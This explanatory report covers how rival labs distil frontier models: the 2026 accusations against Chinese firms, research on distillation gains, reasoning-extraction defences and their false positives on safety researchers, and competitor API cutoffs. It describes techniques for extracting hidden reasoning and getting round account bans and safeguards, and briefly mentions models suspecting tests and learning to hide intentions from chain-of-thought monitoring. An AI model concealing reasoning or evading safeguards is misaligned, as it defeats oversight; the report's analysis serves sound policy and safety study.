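*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared student models trained on full reasoning with student models trained on final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% after training on the reasoning and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. These gaps probably exaggerate how much skill passed from teacher to student, because a student that learns to reply with only the answer also stops writing out working that it could already do.

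The difference is smaller on practical tasks. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 250 characters lowered success to 26.8%, which was worse than removing the reasoning.

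Anthropic ran its own test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. 许 reported that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points but still left the copier with a capable model. Allouah and colleagues also found that students gained some real ability from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide.

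A copier may also be able to write its own reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) produced reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. With the same questions and answers, this reasoning beat the teacher's by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. A version that used no text from Claude or OpenAI's models did about as well. Its answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow distillation. If others can repeat this, developers will gain less from hiding their models' reasoning than the earlier experiments suggest.

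### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude on an industrial scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot collected examples of coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct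 Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and on coordinating software tools.

Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't verify the attribution. None of the three companies appears to have responded publicly to the accusation.

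The fraudulent accounts are weak evidence of copying, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and a Chinese company would have to disguise itself to use Claude for anything, including ordinary programming. The better evidence that these companies were gathering training data is their prompts, which Anthropic described as highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the companies collected 16 billion tokens. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had about 10 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, had about 10 billion. But examples in OpenThoughts 3 average over 8,000 tokens, so 1,000 is probably too low for answers that include reasoning. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens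 per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion.

Two other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out Gemini's reasoning. The group attributed attempts to copy Google's models to private companies around the world and to researchers.

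### Later accusations

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of the largest distillation campaign yet. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, puts the alleged campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. Alibaba had not replied when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered the accusation for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

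By September Anthropic had added more companies, SenseTime among them, and its counts had risen sharply.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Conduct alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
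| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same, and extracted reasoning that Anthropic had hidden |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
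| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges |

These numbers measure how much the companies used Claude, so they overstate how many training examples the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer paying customers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

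American security agencies went further than Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1, which made the company famous.

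China's government responded that month by warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

### What experiments show about the gain

The best-known early test found that a rival gained very little by copying a model's output. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters initially judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy.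 Starting from a better base model helped much more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

By 2025 researchers had better base models and could train on long written reasoning. The s1 group took its 1,000 solutions from a Google model that showed its reasoning at the time, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think for longer. It scored higher on this test than OpenAI's o1-preview but lower than the full o1. The researchers thought that the base model already had most of the ability and that the examples taught it to use that ability. Google soon hid Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert suspects it did so for fear of distillation.

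A thousand solutions is fewer than the university group from the first section would collect in an ordinary safety test, so a developer can't assume that so few answers are useless for training. But a model would need much more than a good AIME score before it could take the developer's customers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME, a math exam. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model's examples worked better and needed far less computing. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

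However, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. OpenThoughts 3 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples and reached 53% on the 2025 AIME. It used QwQ-32B as the teacher because that model produced better students than R1 did, even though R1 scored higher on the usual tests. Similarly, *TraceForge*'s reasoning and accompanying answers produced students 21 and 35 points better than Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers did.

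### Large gains or small ones

Anthropic says the gains are large. In February it attributed Chinese laboratories' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. In September it said its own research had found significant improvements in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it gave no figures for that research. The SWE-bench scores it released in October show how much full reasoning adds to summaries, but not how much a company gains by distilling at all.

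Lambert thinks public research points to a smaller effect. He says that training on another model's answers is only the beginning of a long process, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, for which the student model has to generate its own attempts. He also points out that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to get better results by switching to the strongest teachers. But he expects distillation to help a good deal when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes frontier outputs as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but suggests that Chinese progress probably wouldn't slow much without them.

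In February Lambert judged that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model. That was reasonable for that number, but Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many in two weeks of July, so his conclusion about DeepSeek is now of limited use. Even in February, he thought the amounts attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models, though he didn't consider them crucial.

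The security agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on that model. Anthropic's September account doesn't support the agencies' claim either. In it, Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the case it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence that they haven't published.

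Stan, citing The Information, writes that in 2023 the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. Several smaller companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. This is only weak evidence that distillation helps, because the companies differ in many other ways. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent laboratories, because they lack the data that large technology companies have.

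Anthropic and Lambert both have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model that others are copying and Lambert has used other models' outputs to build open models. Most of the public experiments use small student models, and none compares a frontier-scale model trained with copied data against the same model trained without it. On the present evidence, distillation can save a rival a lot of time in acquiring a skill that the teacher already has, but it is much less clear that it can make the rival's model as good as the teacher. A company that spends money on thousands of disguised accounts presumably thinks the teacher's answers are worth having, but they may only be cheaper than the computing power it would otherwise need.

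### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic's main public-interest argument is that a copy can have Claude's abilities without its protections. In February it warned that governments could use such models for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance, and that the risk grows if the copy's developer publishes its weights. It also argued that distillation weakens American chip export controls, because Chinese labs can use it to make progress that observers mistake for proof that the controls have failed.

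A copy can't inherit the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, because these run on the developer's own servers and the student learns only from the model's answers. But a student can learn to refuse requests from examples. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. A copier that filters out refusals, or never asks a dangerous question, will lose this benefit. It can also train its own model to refuse, but if it publishes the weights, users can remove that training.

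Anthropic also claims that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects, because general reasoning carries over to them. It published no numbers for this claim either. If the claim is right, a developer couldn't make copying safe just by blocking dangerous questions.

Zhipu is the most direct example. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public data about software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade solutions they collected from another American model. They had first tried Claude Fable but gave up when its safeguards got in the way. Anthropic cited the case again in October to illustrate the danger. Here Zhipu was specifically seeking a hazardous skill, so the worry about safeguards doesn't depend on general reasoning spreading to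 other subjects.

The danger still depends on how much copying improves a company's model. If the company would have published a nearly equal model without copying, copying adds little risk, however poor its safeguards are. Anthropic's safety argument therefore requires evidence on performance that it has mostly not released.

### Objections to the safety argument

Henderson and Lemley's charge of hypocrisy against the contract terms can also be made against the safety argument, since AI developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Western companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling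 model. This was lawful because Moonshot had released Kimi openly. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities could have reached an American competitor that broke no agreement.

The charge of hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's complaint that copying is unfair, but not the claim that a badly protected copy is dangerous, which could be true whatever Anthropic did with the books.

Another objection is that developers are presenting a commercial injury as a security threat. Lambert argues this in an essay that *The Distillation Panic* (2026) summarises. He thinks the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with the abuse of an API through jailbreaks and false identities, and that this confusion has encouraged bills in Congress and other measures that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

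The contract terms partly support this objection. They forbid any rival to distil Claude, even one that pays under its own name and adds excellent safeguards to the resulting model, so safety can't be the only reason for the ban. But Anthropic also describes harm that isn't commercial. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers, and that these requests included passwords and surveillance records. Those customers have a serious complaint even if the copying didn't improve either company's models.

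In September, Anthropic defined illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, which is narrower than its phrase "distillation attacks" might suggest. A university group that trains a small open model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, under its own name, would not meet that definition, though it might still breach Anthropic's terms.

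## Telling copying from research in usage records

Developers look for copying in their usage records, which hold requests, payment details and network addresses but don't show what a customer will do with the answers. Developers also differ in how they define copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. This definition sets no minimum size, unlike Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, so the university group from the first section could meet it by training a small model on GPT's answers without permission.

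### Signs that copiers and researchers share

A single request rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. In February Anthropic published a prompt, similar to ones it had seen repeatedly, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but it points to copying when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

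Developers therefore examine requests in bulk. They look for many requests focused on a few valuable skills, repeated structure, coordination between accounts, and requests for written reasoning. Shared payment methods and matching timing can reveal coordination, and Anthropic found both among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can deal with them together.

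A safety study can easily show most of these signs. To measure a behaviour that occurs in about 1% of answers to within half a percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, a researcher needs roughly 1,500 answers. Testing it under 65 wordings takes nearly 100,000 answers. Lawfare noted that Google reported a campaign of about that size against Gemini in February. The researcher would probably generate the prompts from a template, and would want the reasoning as well as the answers.

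A company copying a model and a researcher studying it can run almost identical experiments. One company that Anthropic accused of copying sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would extract Claude's reasoning. A researcher measuring how well Anthropic protects that reasoning might design the same test. The company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign, whereas the researcher would report them to Anthropic.

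Volume can make research look more suspicious than copying if a developer looks at one account at a time. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 900 per account. Xiaomi's campaign averaged roughly 270 per account over 20 days. A university that sent 100,000 requests from one account in a weekend would look far more suspicious than either campaign until the developer worked out which accounts belonged together.

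| Sign | Copying campaign | Safety study | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to millions of requests, over many accounts | Often tens of thousands, from a few accounts | Only at the extremes |
| Repetition | Similar prompts for many tasks | Similar prompts for many test cases | Poorly |
| Subject | Mostly skills worth selling, such as coding | Often misbehaviour, but sometimes coding or hacking | Partly |
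| Coordination | Accounts under false names act together | Colleagues share a network or payment card under their own names | Well, if the developer checks identities |
| Reasoning | Wanted as training text | Wanted as evidence about behaviour | Poorly |

Deception about identity is probably the most useful of these signs. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that false identities and misrepresented credentials raise a more serious legal question than a breach of the terms of service. But even a false identity doesn't prove copying, as the February accusations showed.

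Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has correctly identified copying. In September, OpenAI linked part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). A mistake could also have effects beyond one company. Because campaigns use several platforms, Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If it wrongly included a research group's details, the group might have trouble with those organizations too.

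### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

In October 2026 Anthropic described defences meant mainly to protect Claude's reasoning. API customers receive the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which they can't read but send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the earlier messages, tools and system prompt (the customer's standing instructions) still match those that produced the block. If they don't, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to let it discard the block. Anthropic says that copiers commonly edit earlier parts of a conversation to get at the reasoning.

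This check first applied to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. Anthropic has also reportedly stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning. On several recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use that block.

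A two-stage classifier blocks requests meant to extract reasoning. Accounts that repeatedly send such requests get tighter usage limits, in addition to the charges for blocked requests and the account closures described earlier.

Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new methods have made the number of reasoning tokens harvested by distillers "10 to 100 times lower than it was before" (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026), a cut of around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that this is Anthropic's own estimate from its own platform. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new protections, and didn't know how long the results would last.

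The estimate doesn't cover final answers or summaries of reasoning, which copiers can still collect and which make reasonably good training data. It presumably also misses any campaign that Anthropic hasn't detected. If the estimated fall applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would still yield reasoning, and the OpenThoughts 3 researchers trained their student model on only 1.2 million examples. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, add that some defences look effective only because their testers stopped before the further training a real copier would do.

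OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described comparable defences in November. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). The company's internal tests used six AI models as attackers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's figures come from staged attacks and Anthropic's from estimates of real ones, so comparing them doesn't show which company protects its reasoning better.

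Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1% and admits that the classifier blocks some legitimate requests. That rate is an average, and it may be higher for researchers because they don't behave like average customers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A developer has 1,000,000 customer organisations, of which 200 distil its models and 5,000 do heavy automated research. A classifier flags 95% of the distillers, 2% of the researchers and 0.05% of the remaining 994,800. That makes 190 distillers, 100 researchers and about 497 others, or 787 organisations in all. The share of flagged organisations that really distil is:

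$$\frac{190}{190 + 100 + 497} \approx 24\%$$

The classifier catches nearly every distiller, yet three-quarters of its flags are wrong, because distillers are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more flags than they do. Changing one rate at a time gives these results:

| Change | Distillers flagged | Researchers flagged | Others flagged | Distillers' share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
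| None | 190 | 100 | 497 | 24% |
| Rate for others falls from 0.05% to 0.01% | 190 | 100 | 99 | 49% |
| Rate for researchers rises from 2% to 10% | 190 | 500 | 497 | 16% |

Wrongly flagging fewer ordinary customers doubles the distillers' share of flagged accounts but doesn't reduce the number of researchers flagged. A developer could make this improvement and report it accurately while still cutting off as many safety studies as before.

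The problem is even harder to see in the overall false-positive rate. In the original example that rate is 0.06%, since the classifier wrongly flags 597 of the 999,800 organisations that don't distil. If the classifier flagged 10% of researchers, the overall rate would still be just under 0.1%. Anthropic's published rate appears to count requests, not organisations, but it could also hide a higher rate among researchers. Anyone judging such a classifier should ask for its false-positive rate among known research accounts.

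A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence from the first. If a reviewer of the 787 flagged organisations confirmed 95% of the distillers and cleared 90% of the rest, about 240 would remain flagged, three-quarters of them distillers. A reviewer who also relied on volume and repetition would repeat many of the classifier's mistakes, so checking identities and payment records would be more useful.

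### What to do after a flag

Closing every flagged account in the example would stop 190 distillers and cut off 597 innocent organisations. The developer has gentler options.

A provider can ask the customer who they are and what they are doing. A university group can point to its staff page and send a study plan, which would be harder for someone using a stolen identity. Anthropic already asks some customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. However, proof of identity doesn't show why the customer wants the answers, and copying can continue while the provider waits for a reply. At the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign, a two-day wait would have let the copier collect nearly six million more answers.

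Slowing the account reduces that loss while the developer waits. The researcher gets fewer answers a day, but they come from the model being studied, so the results remain valid. Slowing most harms studies with a deadline, such as a test that must finish before a model's release.

Falling back to an older model denies a copier the strongest model and keeps an ordinary customer's software running. It works poorly for research unless the developer announces it, because the researcher would otherwise record the older model's answers as the new model's. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for using safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that users couldn't see. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

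Closing the account is the fastest way to stop someone copying a model. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week and takes down whole networks at once. Taking down a whole network makes sense when it is fraudulent, since closing its accounts one by one gives the operator time to move. It is riskier at a university, where unrelated groups may share a network address or a payment card.

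Even closing its accounts may only interrupt a well-funded copier. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. An honest research group has no second pool, so closing its account can stop its work completely.

A developer should usually slow an account that merely resembles a copier's and ask the customer questions at the same time. Stolen payment cards or a hidden network of accounts would justify closing the account immediately. In every case, the developer should tell the customer what it has done, because a researcher who doesn't know about a restriction can't correct for it or appeal.

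### Registering known researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that developers suspended safety researchers' accounts. These suspensions came before the 2026 classifiers, so they show that developers make this mistake but not how often they make it now.

A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a register of research accounts. Each group would name its staff, describe its study and estimate how many requests it would send. The developer would agree not to close the account without talking to the group first. Anthropic already has part of such a system, since it verifies principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, for a programme that offers free or discounted access to Claude. In biology, Anthropic argues that developers will need trusted access programmes as well as filters, so that legitimate scientists can do work the filters would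 block.

If 4,000 of the 5,000 research organisations in the example registered and the classifier stopped flagging them, the number of researchers flagged would fall from 100 to 20. The distillers' share of all flags would rise only from 24% to 27%, so a register would help researchers far more than the developer's reviewers. This may partly explain why a developer would be slow to set one up.

Fraudsters would try to register, as they already have with educational accounts and security research programmes, so registration should protect a group from automatic closure but not from review. A group that registered for 100,000 requests and sent ten million would have to explain the difference.

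### What outsiders lose when reasoning is hidden

Companies typically hide their models' full written reasoning from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Claude now gives a summary instead, which is less useful for finding out why it behaved as it did.

Suppose a model behaves well in 100 tests, but in 30 of them it writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. A researcher who could read the full reasoning would doubt that the good behaviour would continue outside the tests. If the researcher saw only summaries, and these mentioned the suspicion in just 10 cases, the researcher would underestimate the problem by two-thirds and have no way to discover the error.

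A model's written reasoning can give early warning of a problem, though it isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer and may omit what influenced it. O’Shei argues that this reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) has gone wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. He also objects that customers pay for reasoning they can't see.

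Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder to check the developer. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for accidentally letting training reward or penalise what its models wrote in their chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning without giving them up. Redwood warns that nobody should trust the safety assessments of a developer that can't reliably prevent such mistakes, and that outsiders already struggle to tell whether a company is handling things properly. Outsiders who could compare the full reasoning of successive models might notice a suspicious change.

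Anthropic's check on edited conversations also rules out some experiments. A researcher might keep Claude's earlier reasoning but change a message before it, to see whether Claude still reaches the same conclusion. On the affected accounts, the API now returns an error or Claude answers without the earlier reasoning, which is a different experiment. On several models, thinking blocks work only for the account that created them, so another group can't continue the original conversation from a shared transcript. Anthropic says this restriction protects privacy, because the blocks can contain personal information that someone sharing a transcript wouldn't see.

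Researchers can develop their methods on open models that show all their reasoning, but they can't learn from those models whether Claude or GPT suspects a test. Given the s1 result, a developer can't assume that releasing the reasoning is safe just because a study is small, though answers to safety questions would probably be less useful for training a rival's model than answers to carefully chosen maths problems. A developer could let approved researchers search the full reasoning on its own computers and take away only counts and short extracts. The researchers could then find out how often the model suspected a test, while a rival would get almost nothing to train on.

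## Cutting off a named competitor

Developers use classifiers and account checks when they have to guess a customer's purpose. Sometimes a developer knows who the customer is and cuts off its access because it is a rival or may soon belong to one. Anthropic did this twice in the summer of 2025. It cut most of its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, and then revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API.

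### Windsurf

Windsurf, a start-up, sold an editor in which an AI model writes and changes code at the programmer's request. Users could choose among models from several companies, including Claude, which Windsurf paid Anthropic to use. The editor competed with Claude Code, but Anthropic kept supplying Claude until reports appeared that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

In early June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf described the effect on users in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which is now on the website of Cognition, the coding software company it later merged with. According to the statement, people on free and trial plans lost direct access to these models at once. They could still use them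 by entering an API key from their own Anthropic account, which meant paying Anthropic themselves. People on paid plans kept the models because Windsurf had some capacity from other suppliers, but Windsurf warned them of shortages. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give people an alternative.

Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, told users that the company had wanted to buy Anthropic's full capacity, and American Bazaar quotes him as being "disappointed by this decision and short notice".

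Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained the decision at a conference that week. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he gave the expected purchase as the main reason, but also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that nobody had confirmed the purchase, and that as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

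OpenAI did not buy Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's executives and key staff, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition. By 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that had previously required their own key. The timing fits Kaplan's main reason better than his second one, though Anthropic was also adding computing power that summer. Either way, the expected sale had left Windsurf's customers with a worse product for about six weeks.

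### OpenAI

WIRED first reported OpenAI's cutoff from Claude on 1 August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5. Other outlets' accounts tend to conflate three different uses of Claude.

OpenAI's engineers had been programming with Claude Code, which was what Anthropic complained about in public. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said it was no surprise that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and compared it with its own models on coding and creative writing. It also tested how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

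The competing-model clause plainly covers an engineer who uses Claude Code to write part of GPT-5 or ChatGPT, but not one who uses it to fix the office room-booking system. In the statement, Nulty didn't say what the staff had written. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI says it used the API to benchmark progress and not to work on its own code, but in the statement she quotes, OpenAI defends the comparisons and doesn't mention Claude Code.

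It is much less clear whether the clause covers the comparisons. Finding out that Claude fixes more bugs than GPT-5 doesn't itself build a product. But if OpenAI's engineers then adjust GPT-5 until it catches up, they have used Claude to help build a competing product. The same is true of safety prompts, since an engineer who sees that Claude handles a message about self-harm better than GPT-5 will presumably try to improve GPT-5. Read literally, the clause would forbid every comparison that a rival acts on, and rivals seldom make comparisons they don't intend to act on.

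Nulty, speaking for Anthropic, promised OpenAI continued access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, calling this standard practice in the industry. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, had defended OpenAI's conduct in nearly the same words. "It's industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety," she said, in a statement that Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* gives in full. She called the cutoff disappointing because OpenAI's own API remained open to Anthropic. The two companies publicly agreed about benchmarking and safety testing, so the remaining dispute was about programming.

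That makes it odd that Anthropic revoked the API access OpenAI had been using for the comparisons. Anthropic may have meant to replace general access with an account limited to testing. The Decoder reported that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify, and it is unclear how much access OpenAI got back, or when. The two companies did test each other's models in a joint safety exercise that summer, but that doesn't replace routine access.

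### Later cases

The table below covers the better-known cases between large AI companies. It leaves out refusals based on a customer's country or its owners' nationality. It can't be complete, because a company that turns down a rival has little reason to announce it.

| Supplier and customer | Date | Stated ground | Notice | Exception for safety testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf | June 2025 | Reported purchase by OpenAI; limited computing power | Less than a week | None reported | Direct access to a newer model for paying users by mid-July |
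| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2025 | Staff used Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 | None reported | Promised | Extent of later access unclear |
| Anthropic and xAI | January 2026 | A policy towards "major competitors", as relayed by Cursor | None apparent | None reported | xAI reportedly went on using Claude by other routes |
| Google and Meta | About March 2026 | Too little capacity to meet Meta's demand | Not reported | None reported | Meta received less Gemini capacity than it wanted |
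| OpenAI and Cursor, after SpaceX bought it | August 2026 | Doubt that SpaceX would obey the terms | 76 days | None mentioned | OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December |

Anthropic made three of the five decisions by suppliers. Demand may explain this as much as strictness does, because Claude was the model that programmers at rival companies most wanted to use at the time.

Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in January 2026. They had been using it in Cursor, an editor similar to Windsurf, and found out when the models stopped responding. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Cursor had described the cutoff as "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*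 adds that Wu expected the cutoff to reduce productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding models.

If Anthropic had such a policy, it didn't apply it to every major competitor. Huxiu's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), a Chinese account of restrictions between large AI companies, says that some teams at Google DeepMind were still using Claude Code in April 2026, including people who worked on Gemini. Google may have had Anthropic's permission, since it has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

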